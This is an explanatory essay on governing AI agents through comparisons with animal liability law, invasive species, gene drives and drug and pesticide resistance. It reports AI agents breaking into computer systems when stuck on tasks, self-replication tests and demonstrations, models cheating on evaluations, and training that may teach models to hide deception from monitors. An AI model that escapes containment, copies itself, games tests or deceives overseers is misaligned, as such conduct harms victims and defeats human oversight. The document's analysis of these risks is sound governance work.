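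Their argument also assumes that agents cannot get resources outside an A-corp. OpenAI's agents had no money, yet they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An agent that can take over somebody else's computers does not need money to get computing power. Oliver's objection also applies, since an agent that protects the A-corp's funds has a reason to hide any accident that would cost money. Human executives sometimes do the same, but a company can usually rely on some of its staff to object or report it.

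An ordinary company could issue certificates and limited permissions to its AI agents without letting them own anything. Banks, shops and software registries could then refuse to deal with an agent that has no named owner. A hacker's agent would break in without a certificate, so the scheme would be most useful for agents that trade, book and negotiate, where a missing certificate would stop the deal before anyone lost money.

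## What do animals and released organisms teach about things people do not direct?

An employer can explain a rule to a clerk and dismiss one who breaks it. Neither works with a dog, but courts have been deciding for centuries who pays when a dog bites. Biologists have also deliberately released animals and viruses, sometimes with results they could not undo. The lessons from both fields don't depend on a person having chosen the harmful act, so they may apply to AI agents.

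### Who pays for what an animal does?

Judges in England and the United States traditionally treated wild and domestic animals differently. Anyone who kept a lion or a bear had to pay for the injuries it caused, however careful they had been, because such an animal is dangerous by nature and nobody has to keep one. The owner of a dog or a horse was liable regardless of care only if they knew that particular animal was dangerous, often because it had attacked someone before. Many US states now make dog owners pay for a first bite as well.

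Britain's Animals Act 1971 kept this division with some changes. The keeper of an animal from a "dangerous species" is strictly liable. The keeper of any other animal is strictly liable only if they knew of a dangerous trait, even one that appears only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses in Devon, and they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The owners had fenced the field adequately, but the House of Lords still made them pay the injured driver, by three votes to two, because they knew that panicking horses are dangerous.

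AI developers are now in a similar position. They know that most agents do ordinary work without breaking into anything, but that several broke in when they could not finish a task in 2026.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting the Animals Act for AI agents, so that a user who releases one would be liable for the harm it causes, whatever they had intended. It also notes that if agents go wrong rarely and at random, a user can hardly know that theirs is dangerous. This is a problem for a rule that depends on known traits, but the keeper of a tiger is liable even if that tiger has never shown any aggression. Lawmakers could treat some AI agents in the same way, such as those able to hack computers without help. The class would be harder to define than a species, because an agent's danger also depends on its tools and permissions. Lawmakers would also have to decide who the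 keeper is, because the developer does most of an AI agent's training, whereas a dog's owner usually trains the dog.

Some AI agents may outlast their owners. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent that keeps running after its owner has died, and one whose owner hides behind anonymous companies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls such agents "feral" and notes that the law holds nobody responsible for harm done by feral animals. The Animals Act offers a partial remedy, because a person who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) reaches a similar result for an imagined "Orphan AI", arguing that strict liability could make the company behind the system answer for its acts, even if the company could not have foreseen that the system would escape control. Either rule gives the victim someone to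 sue, but the victim still has to find that person or company, who may be unable to pay.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, have based a fuller scheme on animal law. It sorts AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, which depends mainly on whether a person or organisation is responsible for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* traces the classes to medieval England, where people kept working dogs, regulated dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves. The examples in the table come from that article and Harvard Gazette's interview with Weinstock, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*.

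| Class | Danger | Owner within reach? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot; New York City's chatbot for small businesses, which wrongly told owners they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; a system that ranks emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
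| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Owners are responsible for both Pomeranians and pit bulls, but pit bulls are regulated more closely. Weinstock worries most about AI agents that resemble wolves, which he thinks could arise when agents delegate to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can trace an act to a person. He also describes agents that people set running and forget, which he likens to stray dogs. The researchers want governments to keep dangerous ownerless agents away from anything they could damage. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would record an agent's owner, identity, permissions, capabilities and authority.

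By the framework's own test, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were pit bulls, though Harvard Magazine presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents belonged to OpenAI, ran on computers it controlled, and left Hugging Face with an obvious company to pursue. The confusion arises because Weinstock describes domesticity as either a link to a responsible party or the degree of control people have over the system. In the Devon case, the owners had lost control of their horses, and the court easily identified who should pay. If lawmakers treated every agent that gets out of control as ownerless, they would give developers an excuse that horse owners don't have.

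For agents that nobody can trace, Weinstock suggests a kind of corporate liability, with insurance pools or government funds to compensate victims. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She writes that nonhuman legal persons have always had human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An untraceable agent would have no such person. But an insurance pool would work without legal personhood. In Britain, for example, drivers' insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, without treating cars as legal persons.

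### Three releases and what the tests missed

Liability is much less useful for an animal that breeds in the wild, because the damage can grow far beyond what any keeper could pay.

In 1935 Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles whose grubs were destroying sugar cane. The toads bred quickly in captivity, and the bureau released thousands of their young within months. The main evidence for the plan was a study from Puerto Rico, in which Raquel Dexter cut open toads' stomachs and found many insect pests. Nobody tested whether the toads would catch these particular beetles, which feed high on the cane where a toad cannot reach them, or how the toads would affect native animals. The toads are poisonous and have killed large numbers of predators such as the northern quoll, a small marsupial.

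Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned at the time that the cane toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government banned further releases late in 1935 but lifted the ban the next year under pressure from the sugar industry. Toads have since spread across northern Australia into Western Australia. The invasion front moved about 10 kilometres a year at first and more than 50 by the 2000s, when the leading toads had longer legs than those behind them. Trapping can reduce their numbers locally, but no one has found a way to remove them from the continent.

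The release of the cactus moth was much better prepared. By the 1920s prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, had covered about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. Scientists offered caterpillars of an Argentine moth a range of crops and other useful plants, and found that the caterpillars would live only on cacti. Australia has no native cacti. Releases began in 1926, and by the early 1930s the caterpillars had destroyed most of the infestation.

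In 1957 officials took the moth to the Caribbean island of Nevis to control local prickly pears. It spread from island to island and reached Florida by 1989, either by flying or in shipments of ornamental cacti. There it attacked native species, some of them already rare, and it threatens Mexico, where farmers grow prickly pear for food. Mexico eliminated outbreaks on two small islands in the 2000s, so people could remove the moth when they found it early and in a confined place. The Australian tests had correctly shown that the moth ate only cacti, but this was reassuring only because Australia has no native cacti. Similarly, reassuring tests of a model in a chat window may not hold in other settings.

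The third release was an accident. From 1991, Australian scientists in a secure laboratory tested a rabbit-killing virus, then known as rabbit calicivirus, on about 30 other species and found no sign that it would infect them. In March 1995 they began a trial in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to learn how the virus spread among rabbits. Fences kept the test rabbits in, but in October the virus reached the mainland, probably carried by flies. Officials killed rabbits around the first mainland outbreak, but the virus then appeared hundreds of kilometres inland. Within about two months it had killed an estimated 10 million rabbits.

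The Australian government approved a national release in 1996, when it could no longer prevent one. New Zealand refused to import the virus in 1997, and farmers there smuggled it in within weeks. On the whole, the Australian escape helped native wildlife, because rabbit numbers fell by as much as 95% in some dry areas and plants and small mammals recovered. Laboratory tests had predicted the effect on other species well, but the containment plan failed. AI developers likewise need separate evidence about what an agent will do and whether the test environment will hold it. The virus also escaped before anyone had applied for its general release, just as OpenAI's agents broke out during tests rather than after a sale. Requiring approval only before a product goes on the market would have come too late in both cases.

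### Gene drives

Geneticists have since worked out how to make a genetic change spread by itself. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half its offspring, but more than half inherit a genetic element called a gene drive, so it spreads through a population. In the most common design, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome where the drive is missing, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap.

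Suppose this copying succeeds in a fraction *c* of cases. An animal with one copy then passes the drive to a fraction (1 + *c*)/2 of its offspring, which is 95% if *c* is 0.9. Let *p* be the drive's share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If animals mate at random and the drive does not harm its carriers, the share in the next generation is

p' = p + c·p(1−p).

The added term comes from animals with one copy. They make up 2*p*(1−*p*) of the population, and each passes the drive to a share of its offspring that is *c*/2 higher than it would be for an ordinary gene. With *c* at 0.9, a drive that starts at 1% reaches 12.2% in the fourth generation, 58.4% in the seventh and more than 99% in the tenth. An ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers, for which *c* is zero, would on average stay at 1%. Mosquitoes can go through seven generations in less than a year.

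Real populations do not mix this evenly, some animals resist the cut, and many drives are meant to harm their carriers. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile when they inherit two copies, and it caused caged populations to collapse within 7 to 11 generations. Researchers can learn little from caged populations about how a drive would move between villages, or what would happen at a border where one country had agreed to a release and its neighbour had not.

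Because a release may be permanent, some researchers design gene drives to stop by themselves. In a split drive, the gene for the cutting enzyme sits elsewhere in the genome and is inherited in the ordinary way, so the drive stalls as the enzyme becomes rare. Other designs spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, so people could reverse a release by adding enough ordinary mosquitoes. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which cites early gene-drive research, argues that collaboration also creates a population threshold for the takeoff of AI agents. If that is right, limiting how many agents can exchange messages could keep a group below its threshold. This matters because about 1,200 agents shared a message board in July.

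The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, revised in 2021, sets out four phases: laboratory and cage studies, confined field trials, staged open releases, and monitoring after wider use. A team has to show that the results of each phase justify the next. This phased approach is harder for a gene drive, which could spread from even a small open trial. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive, but favoured continued research and phased testing. Countries in the UN biodiversity treaty agreed in 2018 that anyone planning a release should first assess its risks case by case and, where appropriate, obtain the consent of affected communities.

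By the end of 2025 no team had announced a gene-drive release in the wild. Researchers in Tanzania had reported laboratory work on mosquitoes designed to block malaria with a drive that cannot spread alone. Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College, had gone furthest towards field trials in Burkina Faso, where it released sterile males without a drive in 2019. In August 2025 it released another strain, also without a drive, with the national regulators' approval. Later that month, after a campaign by civil-society groups, the government halted all the project's work in the country and ordered the team to destroy its samples. The decision could take full effect because these mosquitoes could not spread through the wild population, but it would have had much less effect after the release of a full drive.

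### Can AI agents copy themselves?

Toads and gene drives are hard to take back because they multiply. AI agents could do the same only if they could copy themselves onto new computers and keep running there. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divided this ability into obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), installing the model on new machines, and staying there. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found that the models posed no credible threat at that point but were improving rapidly.

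AISI later reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying time from a cloud provider. Models did best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI warned that the tasks simplify the real actions and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that the institute had no evidence yet of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The scores therefore measure what models can do when a tester asks, much as a laboratory measures how many eggs a toad lays.

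In May 2026, Alena Air and colleagues showed models hacking into computers and copying themselves there, probably the first demonstration of its kind according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). The researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, and real networks often have stronger defences. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so moving one around a monitored network would probably attract attention.

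Smaller models might avoid that problem. In October 2026 Anthropic said its experiments suggested that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. In one experiment its researchers ran a small model across 15 television boxes. Critics replied that the tests were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that nothing had replicated, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). These objections are serious, because an agent directed from elsewhere stops when somebody finds and disconnects the controlling computer.

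Bonifacic (2026) writes in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the threat of self-replicating AI is less novel than it seems. In 2016 Mirai, an ordinary program that tried common factory passwords, took over about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices. An AI agent could also look for another way in when the passwords fail.

Copying software is also simpler than breeding. Organisms carrying a gene drive must mate to spread it, and in the example above the drive at first multiplies by no more than 1.9 in each generation. If a program and all its copies each made one new copy a day, their number would double daily and pass 1,000 in ten days, continuing until they ran out of computers they could enter. But the copies would not combine traits from two parents, and they would be identical unless the program changed its own files. One security patch might therefore stop all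 of them, whereas a few rabbits usually survive a new disease.

| | Released organism | AI agent on its developer's servers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | Often nobody, once it breeds widely | The developer | Only the holders of each copy |
| How it multiplies | Breeding | The developer, a customer or the agent starts more copies | People copy the files |
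| How it changes | Mutation and mixing of genes | Updates, new instructions, saved notes | Anyone can retrain it |
| What it needs | Food and a suitable climate | Electricity, computing time and a working account | A sufficiently powerful computer |

The comparison with toads is strongest for a model that anyone can download. AISI notes that people can cheaply remove such a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that its maker cannot patch a weakness in copies that others hold. An agent on its developer's servers is more like an animal in an enclosure, and the risk depends mainly on how good the enclosure is. Even then, the effects of the agent's actions can outlast it, as with Mythos 5's malicious package.

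Unlike a released toad, an AI agent needs a computer, which people can switch off. But someone has to know which computers to switch off and have authority over them. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years after Microsoft published a fix, largely because their owners did not install it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* claims that people can eradicate animals as a last resort but cannot eradicate agents built on blockchains, which are shared records that no single person can alter. This claim fits a small program stored on the blockchain better than a capable AI agent, whose language model would still need a computer that somebody pays for.

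### Who should have to prove what before a release?

Under product law, a company can usually sell first, and an injured customer must later prove a defect. Under animal law, a person can keep a lion but must pay for any harm it causes. Laws on invasive species can be stricter. Since the 1990s, Australia has assessed new kinds of plant before allowing their import, and New Zealand forbids the import of a new organism unless its regulator approves. The importer must supply the evidence, and a plant stays out if too little is known about it. The main US law on harmful wildlife instead restricts the animals officials have listed and leaves most others alone.

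Comparing AI to an invasive species therefore implies that it should need approval before release, as *Certified Safe* proposed by analogy with medicines. But medicines need approval because patients cannot judge them for themselves, whereas invasive species are regulated because recall and compensation may both fail after a release.

The main objection is that most releases do little harm. The ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a rough "tens rule", under which about one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about one pest per 1,000 imported species. Suppose a screening test catches 90% of pests and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless species. For every 1,000 species screened, it would stop 0.9 pests on average and turn away about 100 harmless species. The test would be worth using only if a pest cost more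 than about 110 times what a harmless species brings in.

Deliberate biological control has an even better safety record. In 2014 Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 agents released against weeds and found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99% of them. Delay also does harm, because malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children who would benefit from a gene drive that worked.

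These figures are a good reason not to treat every new AI product as a potential cane toad, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The tens rule varies greatly between groups, and Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the vertebrates moved between Europe and North America succeeded at each stage. Biological weed control has a good record partly because the control organisms must pass tests before release, so that record is not evidence that the tests are unnecessary. A pest can easily cost more than 110 times what an ordinary garden plant is worth. Reuben Keller and colleagues estimated in 2007 that Australia's plant screening saves more money than it costs, even after allowing for the harmless plants it keeps out.

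Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents. Millions of harmless uses show that an ordinary customer-service agent needs no biosafety review, but they are weak evidence about a model that could copy itself, since no such model has yet spread.

How far the burden of proof should move depends on whether anyone could still stop the system after its release. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers, with tested limits and a reliable way to shut it down, can correct a mistake, so liability and monitoring may be enough. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities loses that control, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence of safety first. The WHO's phases suggest how to obtain it. The developer could offer the model only through its own servers for several months, let outside testers try to make it escape or copy itself, and publish the weights after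 seeing the results. Smaller companies and researchers would have to wait longer for models they can run themselves, but the developer could reduce this drawback by publishing weaker models without delay.

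## What does drug and pesticide resistance teach about systems that adapt to controls?

Officials regulate released organisms mainly because of where they might spread. With microbes and crop pests, another problem is that a control may work well at first and then stop working after a few years of use. This breaks the fourth premise behind lessons from tools, that a thing does not respond to the rules placed on it. Bacteria and caterpillars adapt without planning or choosing to, and doctors and farmers have dealt with such adaptation for about 80 years.

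### Why do drugs and insecticides stop working?

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance almost as soon as the drug came into wide use. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) imagined a Mr X who buys the drug for a sore throat and takes too little of it. The surviving bacteria infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia after penicillin fails to cure her. Fleming held Mr X responsible and gave the moral as "If you use penicillin, use enough."

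Resistance to a drug spreads by selection, the process by which variants that survive a pressure become more common. A few bacteria in a large population may already have a mutation that protects them. The drug kills the others, and the survivors multiply. The bacteria do not learn in this process, although Fleming wrote that a small dose would "educate" them.

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found strong evidence that resistance mutations arise before bacteria encounter the threat. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, then exposed each to a virus that kills them. If the virus had caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Most had few or none, but a few had many, because a mutation early in a culture's growth had left many descendants before the virus arrived. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species.

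Insects adapted to DDT just as quickly. Armies and health services began using it widely in the mid-1940s, and by 1947 houseflies in Sweden and Italy were surviving it. Malaria mosquitoes in Greece followed in the early 1950s. When the World Health Organization (WHO) launched its campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, its experts argued for speed partly because they expected DDT to lose its effect. The WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, partly because of resistance.

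*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset et al., 2024) estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the drugs had worked. Its broader estimate of 4.71 million counts all deaths that would not have happened without the resistant infections. It forecasts 1.91 million direct deaths a year by 2050. The WHO found that one in six bacterial infections recorded in 2023 resisted the usual treatments, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques : l'OMS alerte sur un risque de 39 millions de morts* (2026).

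The death figures come from models and may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than modelling had suggested.

### Why would a farmer leave some pests alive?

Since 1996 farmers have grown Bt crops, which carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetles. To slow resistance, regulators in several countries require farmers to plant a refuge of ordinary crop nearby, where susceptible insects can survive and breed.

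Suppose a gene variant, or allele, protects an insect only if the insect inherits a copy from both parents. Geneticists call such an allele recessive. If its frequency *q* is 0.001, one gene copy in 1,000 is the resistant kind. Among a million insects, about one has two copies, 1,998 have one, and the rest have none.

If the whole area is planted with Bt crop, only insects with two copies of the resistance allele survive, so all their offspring are resistant. If 5% of the land is refuge instead, about 50,000 insects survive there, and only 100 or so carry even one copy. A resistant insect from the Bt crop will therefore almost certainly mate with a susceptible one from the refuge, and their offspring will inherit a single copy and die on the Bt crop.

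If a fraction *s* of the land is refuge, and insects spread evenly and mate at random, the allele's frequency in the next generation is

q' = [q² + s·q(1−q)] / [s + (1−s)·q²].

The numerator counts resistant copies among the survivors. Insects with two copies survive everywhere, and those with one survive only on the refuge. The denominator is the share of all insects that survive. With *s* at 0.05 and *q* at 0.001, the new frequency is about 0.00102.

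| Land left as refuge | Copies an insect needs to survive | Frequency after one generation | Generations until frequency passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | Two | 0.00102 | 59 |
| 20% | Two | 0.001004 | More than 250 |
| 5% | One | 0.019 | 3 |

The 5% refuge delays resistance but does not prevent it. After 50 generations its frequency is only about 1%, but nine generations later it is 85%. A farmer watching the first 50 generations would see almost no warning.

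The last row shows why Fleming's advice to use enough also applies to crops. A weak dose may let insects with one copy of the resistance gene survive, and resistance then takes over almost at once despite the refuge. Seed companies therefore try to make plants toxic enough to kill these insects.

### Have refuges worked?

Arizona's cotton farmers came close to the conditions in this calculation. Their main pest was the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds inside the boll. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports that its resistance was fully recessive, that the minimum refuge was 5%, and that farmers followed the rules on 70 to 100% of Bt fields, depending on the region. The pest stayed susceptible, and in 2018 the US government declared it eradicated from the mainland's cotton areas. Refuges were not the only reason, because ordinary cotton covered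 more than a quarter of Arizona's cotton land in those years, and the eradication programme later released huge numbers of sterile moths.

India had much worse results with the same insect. The government required farmers to plant at least 20% ordinary cotton, but most did not. Researchers found resistance in insects collected in 2008, six years after legal planting began. A newer cotton with two Bt proteins had also stopped working in many places by 2015. In *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023) compared resistant insects from India, China and the United States and found mutations in the same genes. They attributed the different results to management rather than genetics.

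China had no refuge rule, and its pink bollworms began to show slight resistance to Bt cotton between 2008 and 2010. Farmers then happened to switch to cheaper seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, so about 25% of the plants in their fields were ordinary cotton. The insects became susceptible again. The switch saved Chinese farmers money, whereas Indian farmers had to give up some protection to obey their refuge rule.

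Another Chinese case tested refuges under harder conditions, because a single copy of the resistance mutation was enough to protect the insect. In the cotton bollworm, this mutation rose from a frequency of 0.001 in 2006 to 0.10 in 2016. Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, expected it to keep rising fast, but it was still 0.10 in 2020. Over the same period, farmers had replaced much of their cotton with maize and other crops for economic reasons, which raised the effective refuge from an average of 66% to 85%. In the researchers' simulations, the mutation would have passed 0.75 by 2007 without refuges. But the switch in crops also brought more moths and more damage to other crops.

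Refuges help less if resistance is already common. In the western corn rootworm, a maize pest, researchers put the starting frequencies of resistance to two Bt proteins at 0.2 and 0.075. *Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance* reports that farmers in Iowa saw resistance six years after maize with one protein went on sale, eight years after maize with the other, and only four years after maize with both.

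Resistance had seriously weakened Bt crops in three cases worldwide by 2005 and in 26 by 2020, according to Guan and colleagues. But *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*, a review of 161 studies, found that most of the moth and butterfly pest populations it covered were still susceptible.

### What is the counterpart in AI?

Training can affect an AI model somewhat as a drug affects bacteria. It makes rewarded behaviour more common, so if the program that scores a model's attempts penalises only the failures it detects, the others can survive.

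Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming tasks. It works honestly on 900 and succeeds on half of them. It cheats on the other 100, and the scorer detects 90 of those cases. The model is rewarded for 450 honest attempts and ten dishonest ones. If training made each behaviour's share of the next round proportional to its rewards, the scorer would detect no cheating after the first round. But the ratio of undetected cheating to honest work would start at 1 to 90 and double every round, so most attempts would be dishonest after seven rounds.

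Real training is less mechanical than this. It adjusts one large set of numbers, so penalising the cheating it detects may also reduce the cheating it misses. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports some evidence that this happens. With Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, OpenAI trained two models to consult written rules against deception before acting. The researchers then measured covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. In more than 180 test settings that other researchers had built separately from the training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other.

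However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and models behave better when they know this. On conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, although OpenAI measured it differently there and warns against comparing the figures directly. It also points out that a model that has stopped deceiving people looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide its deception. Ordinary training for ability also made models better at recognising tests, so developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving out the training against deception.

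A developer can also select for hidden faults without training on a test. If it makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest detected failures, it may pick the best-behaved version or the one that best escapes detection.

An AI agent that finds a way around a barrier during a single task is adapting without selection. The underlying model usually does not change while the agent works, and no population of variants dies off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so within days, by trying things and sharing what they found. A refuge would not have slowed them, because it works by changing which insects breed. Developers need secure limits and live monitoring to control this behaviour. Adaptation during a task and selection during training can still reinforce each other. If training rewards an agent for getting around a barrier, as some of OpenAI's training did, the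 model may try it more often in later tasks.

METR (2026) encountered such behaviour when it tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating, meaning exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400. METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust, and it notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Entomologists counting live caterpillars on a cotton plant don't have this problem, because every survivor counts, however it survived.

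METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to escape detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Can developers use these lessons?

Farmers and doctors expect pesticides and drugs to become less effective, and they plan to replace them. AI developers and regulators should treat safety tests the same way. A good result on a test that developers have used for two years, on several generations of models, is weaker evidence than the same result on a new test, so approvals based on such tests should expire.

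The closest AI equivalent of a refuge is evidence that developers deliberately keep out of training. They can hold back some tests, and they can avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that training is less likely to teach it to hide its intentions there. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such penalties. Like a farmer who accepts some damage in the refuge, the developer gives up a chance to remove visible faults quickly. But the comparison is loose, because refuge insects dilute resistance by breeding with resistant ones, whereas held-back tests keep the measurement reliable without improving the model.

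India's experience suggests that asking developers to hold tests in reserve will not be enough if they gain by using them. A company that trains on a public test gets a better score but makes the test less useful to everyone. An independent body could write its own tests and keep them private so that developers could not train on them. It would also need to limit how often a company can submit new versions, because a company could adapt its models to a test without seeing it by keeping the best-scoring version each time.

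Watching for failures after release is just as important. In the United States and Canada, companies that develop Bt maize must test insects from areas of heavy planting every year, according to *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology*. This is meant to catch resistance before the crop fails. Rare faults in AI models are similarly easy to miss. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 tasks. Ordinary use soon supplies far more tasks than that, but somebody has to check the records to find the faults. Yearly checks would be too infrequent for AI agents, which can find a new way around a control in an afternoon.

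Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, and some Bt crops make two or more proteins, because a bacterium or insect that survives one may die from another. In the refuge example, one insect in a million resists one protein. If resistance to a second is equally rare and unrelated, only one in a trillion resists both. This advantage disappears quickly when one of the two proteins has already failed, as the rootworm shows. Two monitors for an AI agent may miss the same behavior, and the agent may look for a way past the second after getting past the first, so developers should not multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

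### Where does the comparison fail?

Drug and pesticide resistance depends on genetic variants that already exist or arise by chance, so scientists can estimate how common those variants are and how fast they will spread. An AI agent can read about a control before encountering it, infer how it works and try something no earlier system did. Data from past models are therefore a less reliable guide to the next model than the frequency of resistance variants in pests is to resistance the following year.

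Resistance also often reduces insects' fitness. Resistant bollworms, for example, tend to grow or survive less well on ordinary cotton, so susceptible insects can recover when farmers plant less Bt crop. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) found an average fitness loss of about 30% where pests had not overcome a Bt crop and 14% where they had, although the difference was borderline and depended on leaving out one species. Nobody has shown that hidden misbehaviour in an AI model would fade in the same way if developers stopped penalising it.

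Even in medicine, using fewer antibiotics brings modest gains against resistance. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) estimates that cutting antibiotic use by 10% worldwide would prevent about 38,000 deaths a year from resistance, or 0.5% of deaths from bacterial disease. Doctors keep prescribing antibiotics to people who need them, and developers should likewise keep training models against the faults they find. Preventing infections may do more than cutting antibiotic use. Resistance killed less than half as many children under five in 2021 as in 1990, largely because vaccines and other prevention meant fewer infections to treat. Narrow permissions similarly give AI agents fewer chances to do harm.

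AI developers have a great advantage over doctors, who cannot recall a resistant strain of tuberculosis. A company that finds a serious fault in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model and return to an earlier version the same day. It can also retrain the model, but penalising the detected fault may leave a form of it that the same test misses. Withdrawal is safer until the company knows why the fault arose.

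## Is advanced AI better described as a new kind of mind or species?

Many people who describe AI as a new species or a new kind of mind worry that developers could one day be unable to withdraw a faulty model. But they mean quite different things by these terms, and some make no prediction about AI competing with people.

### Who uses these descriptions?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has both recommended the word "species" for AI and used it as a warning. In a TED talk, Suleyman (2024) said that when his nephew asked him what an AI was, his usual answers about tools and steam power felt defensive. He proposed "something like a new digital species" because he thinks AI systems are more than mere tools, which are entirely subject to human control. He told the audience not to take the phrase too literally, and ended by calling AI a reflection of humanity and, in that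 sense, not a new species.

TED's Chris Anderson then objected that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds. Suleyman accepted that this was a weakness of the metaphor, but thought AI would copy itself only if engineers deliberately gave it the ability. The UK institute's replication tests make that less reassuring, because models have probably picked up some of the necessary skills while getting better at ordinary computer work.

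By September 2026, Suleyman wanted to prevent AI from becoming a new species. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) reports his warning that this could happen if companies gave AI its own objectives and resources.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train Claude, instead describes the model as a "genuinely novel kind of entity" that is neither a digital human nor the robot of science fiction. Claude can run as many copies at once and may have no lasting memory. The document compares creating Claude to raising a child or an animal, but adds that Anthropic has much more influence than a parent and also has a commercial motive. It calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain".

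In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) set aside the question of minds and argue that some AI systems have become a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and businesses. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which can do as it likes. The authors count something as an actor if others must plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Courts came to treat companies as actors for similar practical reasons, without supposing that companies have minds.

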